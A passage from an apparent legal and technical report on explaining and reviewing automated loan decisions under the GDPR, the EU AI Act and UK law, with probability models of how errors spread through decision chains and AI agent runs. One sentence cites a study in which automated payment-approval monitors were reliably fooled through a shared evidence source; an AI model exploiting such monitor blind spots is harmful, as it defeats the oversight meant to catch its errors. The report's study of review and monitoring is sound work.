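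Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter test, under which the information should be complete enough for the data subject to verify its accuracy and see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court of Justice did not repeat this test. The test is hard to reconcile with his other conclusion, that controllers need not disclose algorithms because people without technical expertise cannot understand them. A person who cannot see the formula can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but she cannot directly confirm that the formula produced her score. He suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases might help her understand the decision. They would also give her some help in checking it, though less than the expert's 25 identifiable cases, because she could not confirm that the examples were real.

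### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the beginning. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. As a rule, an Austrian statute denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because national law may not fix in advance the result of weighing the two sides' interests. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the data subject may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the data in the expert's comparison cases. Secrecy may limit what she receives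 but cannot justify refusing her all information.

Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because the duty to explain does not normally extend to the algorithm. He also reported the Vienna court's concern that if a conflict does arise and only a judge sees the details, the data subject may be unable to verify what the company has told her or to contest the decision properly.

The procedure brings in someone who can see much more of a chain than the applicant can. Article 58 of the GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the personal data and other information they need from controllers and processors, so an authority could in principle trace a pay figure from the score back to the payslip, even through several companies. But its task under the judgment is narrower. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should independently check that the controller's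 information was accurate, and the answer covers only how much to disclose. An official could decide that without noticing that the payslip reader had made a mistake.

### Fines for inadequate explanations

German authorities have fined companies that failed to explain automated refusals. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a financial company that automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, then did not give them adequate information when they asked for reasons. The authority fined the company €492,000, treating its extensive cooperation as a substantial mitigating factor. The company accepted the fine.

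*Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, presents the case as a practical consequence of SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The authority cited neither judgment in its statement, but its standard was similar. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way, but he did not ask for an account of every step.

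Berlin's data protection commissioner had applied a similar standard almost two years before the judgment. In May 2023, the commissioner announced a fine against a bank over an automated credit card refusal (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2023). The bank had not given the customer reasons specific to his case even when he asked, and the commissioner concluded that he could not meaningfully contest the decision without them.

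Both fines were for poor explanations, so they show that breaching the duty to explain has financial consequences, but not that better explanations would have exposed errors. The Hamburg customers had good credit, so mistakes seem possible. But the authority did not publish the reasons for the refusals or the company's replies, and a lender may have other grounds for refusing a creditworthy customer.

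### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that deployers, the organisations using AI systems, base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

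The biggest difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If an employee with real discretion refuses the loan after considering the score, Article 22 does not apply, but Article 86 may. As Clyde & Co explain, Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. The right may therefore add little in consumer lending, where the Consumer Credit Directive already requires an explanation.

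Clyde & Co also argue that information about the system's role goes beyond what the GDPR requires. This is plausible where an employee decides, since the applicant could learn how much the score influenced the employee. It would help the applicant less in finding an earlier error, because the duty falls on the lender, whereas in SCHUFA it fell on the agency that calculated the score. The lender could truthfully explain that the score weighed heavily and was too low without having seen the misread pay figure. The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 also suggests a summary, so the article gives applicants no clearer claim to an explanation of every step than Article 15 does.

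It is not certain when people can start using Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It is separate from the proposed GDPR changes that the EU institutions are still negotiating. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act became generally applicable, and 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on classifying and controlling high-risk systems such as those used in access to essential services. The law firm Cobalt includes creditworthiness assessment among the systems with the later date.

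The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The right already exists formally, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue, however, that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

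A transitional rule weakens her position. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. On a literal reading, a lender that uses such a scoring system today owes no explanation under Article 86, and might not owe one after December 2027 either. The European Parliament and Council say that later copies of the same model are also exempt as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. No such deadline applies to a private lender with an unchanged system, so for now its applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

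## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The GDPR mentions human intervention but does not define it, so regulators and courts have had to work out what a person must do for a review to count. They use much the same tests whether the review takes place before the decision or on request.

### The tests in European guidance

Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) welcomed that phrase in the draft. The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018.

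The guidelines contain four tests. The table applies them to a hypothetical employee of the lender.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can approve the loan despite a score of 560 | A manager must approve every exception and never does |
| Competence | She knows how the software estimates income and when it tends to go wrong | She has learned only which button to press |
| Relevant data | She can see the payslip, the debts and the payment history | She can see only the score |
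| Actual consideration | She forms her own view of this applicant | She confirms 200 refusals in one batch |

A lender can prove most of this with job descriptions, training records and access rights. Actual consideration is harder to prove because it depends on what the employee did with a particular file. She could also pass all four tests and still miss the error, because she may read the whole file carefully, including the payslip, without thinking to compare the payslip with the figure the software took from it.

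Later guidance is mostly about the conditions in which reviewers work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. According to *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the EDPS wants operators to be able to override a system without fear of repercussions. The EDPS also lists twelve myths, one of which is that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

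In May 2026 the EDPS turned this work into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and override buttons that are easy to reach. For high-stakes decisions, at least two people should review the case independently, with a formal procedure for settling disagreements. The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of compliance, so an institution that fails to meet some items has not necessarily broken the law.

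The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on its guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and announced the final version that July. The guidance covers human review before a decision is made, which determines whether the decision is solely automated. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of the responses, reports that a few respondents asked instead about review on request, and several asked what legal status the guidance would have.

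### Uber's fraud team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a review team at Uber. The company had permanently deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal, whom it accused of fraud. According to Uber, software first flagged signs of possible fraud. Employees in a specialist risk team then investigated the driver under internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before Uber ended the driver's access to the app. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted in 2021 that people made these decisions.

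The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating them. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

On paper, Uber's process was better than many lenders' would be, since it had specialists, a protocol and a second opinion. Uber lost because it could not prove what the specialists contributed. The court did not need to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, and it did not measure how often the team was right. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what a controller must be able to prove, but not of how many errors such a team would find.

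The missing conversation with the driver is perhaps the most useful part of the case for understanding decision chains. Two employees who read the same flagged data can agree and both be wrong, because neither has information from outside the chain, which the driver might have had. In the loan example, a phone call to ask whether the applicant really earns €1,350 a month would have exposed the misread payslip.

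In another ruling the same day, the court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria behind the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it assigned to them. These intermediate outputs can influence what later happens to a driver, so the order covered steps before the final action against him. However, it did not require anyone at Ola to review how the company had produced each score.

### The UK's statutory test

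The UK put the idea of meaningful review into legislation with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation it kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, are not retroactive, and replace a general ban with a more permissive system based on safeguards. A UK lender can now make solely automated decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, or relies on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interest. It must still explain each significant decision and let people comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

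Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a provision that the 2025 Act inserted into the Data Protection Act 2018, applies the same test to the police and other law enforcement bodies but covers only adverse effects. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

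Parliament did not say how much weight profiling should have. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, that profiling should be considered because it is often complex, which makes the result difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge. That reasoning makes sense for the scoring step in the loan chain. But extracting a pay figure from a payslip does not evaluate anyone, so it is probably not profiling. A lender that follows the statute closely might therefore give its reviewers extra help with the correctly calculated score but none with the document reader, where the mistake occurred.

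Under the draft's five criteria, the reviewer must assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO expects her to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody has looked at the cases outside the sample. Entering data for the system to process does not count either, nor does designing the system.

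Two of the ICO's examples show what it expects of a reviewer. In its discussion of *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the successful candidate has had meaningful human involvement. In the draft guidance, a manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system, and this also counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO does not mention whether the manager checked that the clock was right. If it ran ten minutes fast, the manager could review every entry and still issue an undeserved warning.

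The new articles are in force, but the guidance on them is not final. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026, and its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will follow. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) notes that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, which they do not have to do with ordinary guidance. Organisations seem to need the code, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

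The Act also slightly weakens the lender's incentive to place an employee between the score and the refusal. In the UK, unlike in the EU, the lender usually has no prohibition to avoid, but using an employee still lets it avoid having to offer a review on request.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

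Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. A provider could meet this modest requirement with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, and a person who knows about the tendency may still accept a wrong score. The experiments on overreliance, discussed later, test what people do as well as what they know.

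Article 14 is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for credit scoring, so a lender can rely on one reviewer.

Article 14 does not yet apply to the lender's system. The AI Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and the transitional rule may exempt existing systems for longer. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, it applies from 2 August 2028.

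Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws address human oversight only partly and neglect its quality. The wording supports her argument, since Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed than Article 22 of the GDPR about what a reviewer must be able to do, but contains no standard for how well the reviewer must do it.

### How far back the reviewer must look

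Suppose the applicant contests her refusal and an employee of the lender reviews it. He could check only the last step, where the software compared her score of 560 with the required 600. That comparison is correct, as it would be in nearly every case, so checking it alone would almost never help anyone. Or he could also trace the score back through the income estimate to the payslip.

None of the texts settles this explicitly, but the better reading is that the reviewer must go back as far as the data held by the lender and its suppliers allow. The Working Party's test covers all the relevant data, and the applicant's pay is relevant to whether she can repay a loan. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is more specific, though it does not bind a lender in the EU. Under the draft, reviewers should have access to "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used,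 and must consider any evidence the person adds. A payslip is an original fact, but an extracted figure of €1,350 is not. The ICO also thinks that merely applying a rule set by a human is not a decision. If so, the cut-off of 600 is the part of the chain that least needs review.

However, no text requires a reviewer who has access to the documents to compare each input with its source, or sets a minimum time for doing so. If the applicant writes that her pay is €3,150, the reviewer can hardly consider her evidence without opening the payslip. If she writes only that the refusal is unfair, he could read the income estimate, find it consistent with the score and conclude that he has considered the relevant data.

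His reach also depends on who ran the step that failed.

| Who read the payslip | Can the lender's reviewer open it? | Who must correct the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | Yes | The lender |
| A supplier acting on the lender's instructions | Yes, because the GDPR requires such suppliers to help the lender answer requests | The lender |
| A credit agency that is a separate controller | Only if the agency or the applicant provides it | The agency |

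The rules are weakest in the last row. If the agency read the payslip and sent the lender only a score, then that score, 560, was arguably the original fact that the lender's system used. The ICO wants the lender to tell the applicant whether another controller's data influenced the decision, so that she at least knows where to look. But Article 22 does not give the lender's reviewer a right to inspect the agency's files, and neither the Working Party nor the ICO explains what he should do if the agency refuses. If the applicant sends him the payslip herself, he can see that the score is probably wrong but cannot recalculate it. Because he has the authority to change the result, he may still approve the loan or ask the agency for a new score.

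Since SCHUFA, the applicant can also go to the agency, which must give her its own review if the score plays a determining role. Together the two reviewers could cover the whole chain, but the law does little to connect their work. Suppose the agency corrects its record of her pay and her score rises to 640. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that rectifies personal data to inform the recipients of those data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The agency never sent the lender the pay figure, but it did send a score based on that figure, so the lender should probably receive the new score. Article 19 does not require the lender to reopen the refusal after receiving it.

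She may therefore have to contest the refusal again. Each controller normally has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. If she writes to the lender, then the agency, then the lender again, the correction could take three months, or nine with every extension, and by then she may no longer need the loan.

Dutch authorities such as the tax administration use software to select people for closer inspection. In its advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted such selection without a specific law as long as the organisation investigates the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassesses it periodically. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the selection may only determine whether officials should, for example, make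 enquiries or gather information. A human must meaningfully intervene before the selection has any consequences for the person.

This divides the work sensibly. Testing the whole system can reveal that it selects one group too often, which an official with a single file could never see, while the official can find an error in one person's record that testing might miss. The division works less well for the loan because a low score leads to a refusal rather than further questions.

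In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on the data protection risks of AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the rules on automated decisions across an agent's entire workflow, and that it does not consider human input at one point in a chain necessarily meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) adds that the ICO is concerned about inaccurate information spreading through the chain and affecting later decisions, as happened with the pay figure.

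These statements come closer than the other texts to a duty to check earlier steps in the chain. They are still a regulator's initial expectations, and the ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents only in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). They also don't specify which point in a long workflow needs a human. The ICO refers to "critical moments", but the reading of a payslip would not look critical until someone knew it had gone wrong.

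### Whether anyone must measure detection

None of these laws or guidance documents sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must detect errors, or legally requires anyone to measure that rate. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for the accuracy of the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

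Regulators have suggested easier measurements. In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's summary, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time. The ICO's current draft recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions that people have challenged, since frequent changes may indicate a faulty system, but this leaves out decisions that nobody challenges.

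Neither figure measures how many errors a reviewer finds. Suppose a lender's software produces 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong because of misread payslips. One employee reverses exactly those 20. Another also reverses 20, but 19 of them were correct refusals. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second 5%.

The EDPS checklist is the exception, since it suggests error detection rate as a performance indicator alongside override frequency. To calculate the rate, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. The checklist's method is for testers to regularly insert artificial anomalies and record how accurately and quickly the operators respond, provided that this harms neither the operators' work nor any individual. If the lender planted 50 altered pay figures and its employees caught 30, their detection rate for that kind of error would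 be 60%.

The result depends heavily on where in the chain the testers put the error. An employee who checks the arithmetic of every score would catch 50 planted addition mistakes and still miss the €1,350, because the score built on it adds up. The checklist also recommends sampling a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%, which has a similar weakness. For the 1,000 refusals, that would be 100 logs, including on average two cases with misread payslips. But those logs would show pay of €1,350 at every step, so the auditor would also need the payslips.

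## How errors pass through a chain in theory

The number of faults an auditor finds in 100 logs depends on how many steps she reads and how often she recognises a fault. Basic probability gives a rough idea of how much each matters and how fast the risk of an error grows as a chain gets longer.

### Small risks at many steps

Suppose each step of a chain introduces an error with probability e. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a fault at one step makes a fault at another neither more nor less likely. A single step is then correct with probability 1 − e, and all n steps are correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The probability that the chain contains at least one error is

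1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For 20 steps with an error probability of 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a chain can get before its chance of being free of errors falls to a given level s. If each step is correct with probability p, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Half of all chains contain an error by 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and by 693 steps at 99.9%. They point out that this relies on two simplifications: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and no step corrects an earlier mistake.

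An error in the chain does not always produce a wrong result. If the software had read the loan applicant's pay as €3,510 instead of €3,150, she would still have been in the top income band and received the loan with 640 points. The 18.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of results that such errors make wrong.

### What a reviewer removes

Now add a reviewer who reads each step with probability c and, if the step contains a fault, spots it there with probability d. He finds any given error with probability cd. If he corrects everything he finds, errors survive at a rate of e(1 − cd) per step, and the probability that at least one survives is

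1 − (1 − e(1 − cd))ⁿ

The next table uses an error probability of 1% per step, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2% per step. These rates are illustrative, and the experiments discussed later measured how well people actually perform.

| Steps in the chain | Error left without review | Error left if he reads a quarter | Error left if he reads everything | Clean chains he flags if he reads everything |
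|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 15.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 57.4% | 33.0% | 86.7% |

A reviewer who reads a quarter of the steps finds only 15% of the errors (25% × 60%). Halving the error probability of every step would do more, leaving an error in 9.5% of 20-step chains before any review.

Reading every step leads to more false alarms, because the reviewer may wrongly flag any correct step. Of 1,000 chains with 20 steps, 818 contain no error, and the reviewer flags 272 of those. He flags 407 chains in total, so two thirds of his flags are false alarms.

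People can easily overestimate c. For example, a reviewer who reads only the last three of the five steps in the loan chain cannot find the misread payslip.

A reviewer may also do better than the formula if he knows where to look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In the 88 runs from the main collection, half of the faults that led to failure entered within the first 18% of the run. Someone who read the first quarter of each run would have covered at least half of these starting points, compared with about a quarter if he had read the same number of steps at random. However, a language model located the faults, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether human annotators using the same method agreed with it. When they compared its answers with existing human labels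 of the decisive mistake, the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs.

### Whether errors are independent

The calculation's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose one application in 100 is a blurred scan that causes a separate fault at each of the 20 steps, and the other 99 cause none. The average error probability per step is still 1%, but only 1% of chains contain an error, rather than the 18.2% expected if errors were independent. Review would also be far more effective. A reviewer who read five steps of a faulty chain would have five faults to spot and, with a 60% chance of detecting each, would miss all of them only about 1% of the time.

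Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about half the runs would still have been error-free at turn 69. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns.

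To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that generate a chain of reasoning before they answer did not, so the effect may be small in agents built on them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related result from a task in which the model wrote down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the model's tracking of the counter far more than its processing within each step. A model may therefore keep doing each small task properly while losing track of the value it carries forward.

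If a first error makes later ones more likely, the share of chains with at least one error stays at 18.2%, but those chains contain more errors. If accuracy declines with length even in a chain with no earlier errors, the share rises. For example, it reaches 26.1% if the error probability is 1% per step for the first ten steps and 2% per step for the next ten.

Researchers still disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a long task. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour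 tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. He later concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's success curves cannot support that conclusion. If 500 difficult applications each have a 5% risk of error at every step and 500 easy ones have no risk, the average risk at the first step is 2.5%. After ten steps, about 299 of the difficult applications and all 500 easy ones are still free of errors, and the average risk among them is 1.9%. The average falls only because difficult applications drop out of the error-free group, while the risk for each application stays the same.

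Running the same task repeatedly can help separate these explanations, because tasks that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails differ in difficulty from the others. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a declining risk in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising risk. These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and they may only mean that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. A constant 1% risk per step is therefore a convenient baseline, but a poor way to predict the errors in a particular decision chain.

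Reviewers may not be independent of one another either. To get the probability that two checks both miss an error, Wang and colleagues multiply the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. If two employees each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors get past both. But if both compare the income estimate with the extracted figure and neither opens the payslip, the second employee misses every error the first did, and 40% still get past both.

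Automated checks have the same weakness. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so they are less able to correct erroneous input from one another. Wang and colleagues cite a study of automated monitors that approved payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

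### When later steps correct earlier errors

The calculations so far assume that an error stays in the chain until a reviewer finds it. If each later step instead has a 10% chance of correcting an earlier error, and the error probability is still 1%, 8.2% of 20-step chains would end with an error, almost as few as when a reviewer reads every step. If r is the chance of correction per step, the share of chains that end with an error is e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ).

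Wang and colleagues use a similar model for agents, in which a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% get through. They chose these figures for illustration, but the model shows why the ability to notice and repair errors matters so much in long runs.

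A later step can correct an earlier error only if it has separate information about the same fact and the system responds when the two disagree. In the loan chain, the income step could compare the €1,350 extracted from the payslip with the €3,150 salary payments in the applicant's bank statements, and send the payslip back for a second reading. As the chain stands, the income step receives only the extracted figure, so it cannot correct the error. Rerunning the same software on the payslip would probably produce €1,350 again.

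Consistency between results is a weaker check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent comparing two weather forecasting systems. While repairing a program, it corrected the top half of a formula but forgot the bottom half, so the program overstated the average forecast error, the figure the task required. The ratios and rankings were still correct, and the agent found nothing suspicious when it reviewed its own work.

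In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses completely removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, not those in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered, so it cannot show how often recovery works.

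The design of the whole system also affects recovery. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with 32 tasks that required agents to process several kinds of files, notes that its exact recovery rates depend on the setup. Coordinating agents or validating their work differently could change whether corrupted information is corrected or amplified. A longer run may create more opportunities for both.

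Anyone measuring errors in a chain has to decide whether a correct operation on a wrong input counts as one. Sinha and colleagues judge each step by whether it updates the previous value correctly, even if that value was already wrong. By this standard, the loan chain with the misread payslip contains one error. *ReCAPA* (2026), which proposes measures of how errors spread, also counts a step as wrong if it deviates from the ideal sequence. The loan chain then contains four errors, because the extracted pay, the income estimate, the score and the refusal all differ from what they should have been.

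ReCAPA measures how much an error raises the probability of another error a given number of steps later, and how quickly this extra risk fades. In the loan chain, the extra risk would never fade under the stricter definition, even though no step after the payslip reader had malfunctioned.

### True explanations about the wrong person

The result can be wrong even if the explanation of every step is true. Suppose the software reads the payslip correctly this time, but the matching step selects the record of a stranger with the same name and birth date. The stranger has similar debts but has missed three payments, which reduces the history points from 260 to 190.

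| Step | Explanation of the step |
|---|---|
| 1. Matching | Record 4471 has the applicant's name and birth date and no current address that would rule it out |
| 2. Reading documents | The payslip shows monthly pay of €3,150 |
| 3. Estimating income | Regular pay of €3,150 gives a monthly income of €3,150 |
| 4. Scoring | Income earns 200 points, the debts in the record 180 and its payment history 190, which makes 570 |
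| 5. Cut-off | A score of 570 is below the minimum of 600 |

Every explanation in the table is true, and each step after the first is correct for the input it received. Together they show that the applicant's score is 570 if record 4471 describes her. The refusal also depends on the record describing her, which it does not, and more detail about steps 2 to 5 would not show whose record it is. With her own record, she would have scored 640.

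This error is harder for a reviewer to find than the misread payslip, because opening record 4471 would only confirm the three missed payments. To find it, the reviewer has to ask whether the record belongs to the applicant and compare a detail that differs between the two people, such as a previous address or an account number.

The applicant would notice the mistake herself if she learned that missed payments had counted against her. But if the stranger wrongly matched to her had a better payment history than she did, she might have received a loan she could not afford and had no reason to complain.

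### Why statements about single steps do not combine

Another option is to say, for each step, what would have changed its output. These statements can mislead when there are cut-offs between steps. Suppose the software has again misread the applicant's pay as €1,350, and her debts are now larger, so they earn 160 points instead of 180. Her score is 540, made up of 120 points for income, 160 for debts and 260 for payment history.

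She needed an income of €2,500 to be approved, which would have given her 200 income points and a score of 620. But the explanations of the separate steps could lead her to think that €1,500 was enough. The explanation of the income points could truthfully say that €1,500 would have moved her into a higher band, and the explanation of the final step could truthfully say that a higher score would have led to approval. An income of €1,500 would have raised her income points only to 160 and her score to 580, which still means refusal.

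The smallest change that affects one step may be too small to get past the next cut-off. Because income is scored in bands, the lender has to recalculate the whole chain for each income it wants to mention. If the score rose by a fixed number of points for every extra euro, the lender could convert the applicant's shortfall directly into an amount of income.

Separate statements can also overstate what an applicant needs to change. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least €1,500 and debt repayments of no more than 30% of income. An applicant with a recorded income of €1,350 and repayments of €500 fails both checks. She could have passed the first with an income of €1,500 and the second with repayments of €405. Neither change alone would have been enough, since €500 is still a third of €1,500. Making both changes would have worked, but so would an income of €1,667 with the same repayments,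 which neither statement includes.

A lender that operates every step can avoid these mistakes by changing an input, such as income, and rerunning the whole chain. This is less reliable with an AI agent, which may choose different steps the second time. If the result changes, the lender may need many runs to find out whether the new income or the new steps caused it. When several companies operate the chain, the lender may not be able to rerun all of it.

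### Dividing the result among the original inputs

Companies can still cooperate to work out how much each original input contributed. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For a model, the players are the inputs. The method starts from a comparison person, replaces her data with the applicant's one input at a time, and records how far each replacement changes the output. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over every possible order of replacement:

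φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of inputs. For a given replacement order, S is the set of inputs replaced before input i, and v(S) is the output after those replacements. The sum covers all m! orders.

Suppose a comparison person scores 640 and the applicant scores 560 because of a low income and high debts. In this lender's model, the low income alone would lower the score to 600, and the high debts alone would lower it to 620.

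| Order of replacement | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −40 | −40 |
| Debts first | −60 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −50 | −30 |

The two values add up to −80, the full difference between the applicant and the comparison person. This property is called efficiency.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extended the idea to chains whose models belong to different institutions. Its method, DeepSHAP, works backwards from the result. Suppose the lender attributes 20 points of the applicant's 80-point shortfall to its own income figure and 60 to a credit agency's rating. It sends the 60-point figure to the agency. The applicant's rating is 30 points below the comparison person's, and the agency attributes 20 of those points to missed payments and 10 to recent credit applications. Each rating point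 accounts for two points of the lender's shortfall, so the agency reports 40 for missed payments and 20 for credit applications. The three contributions still add up to 80 points, and neither company has had to reveal its model.

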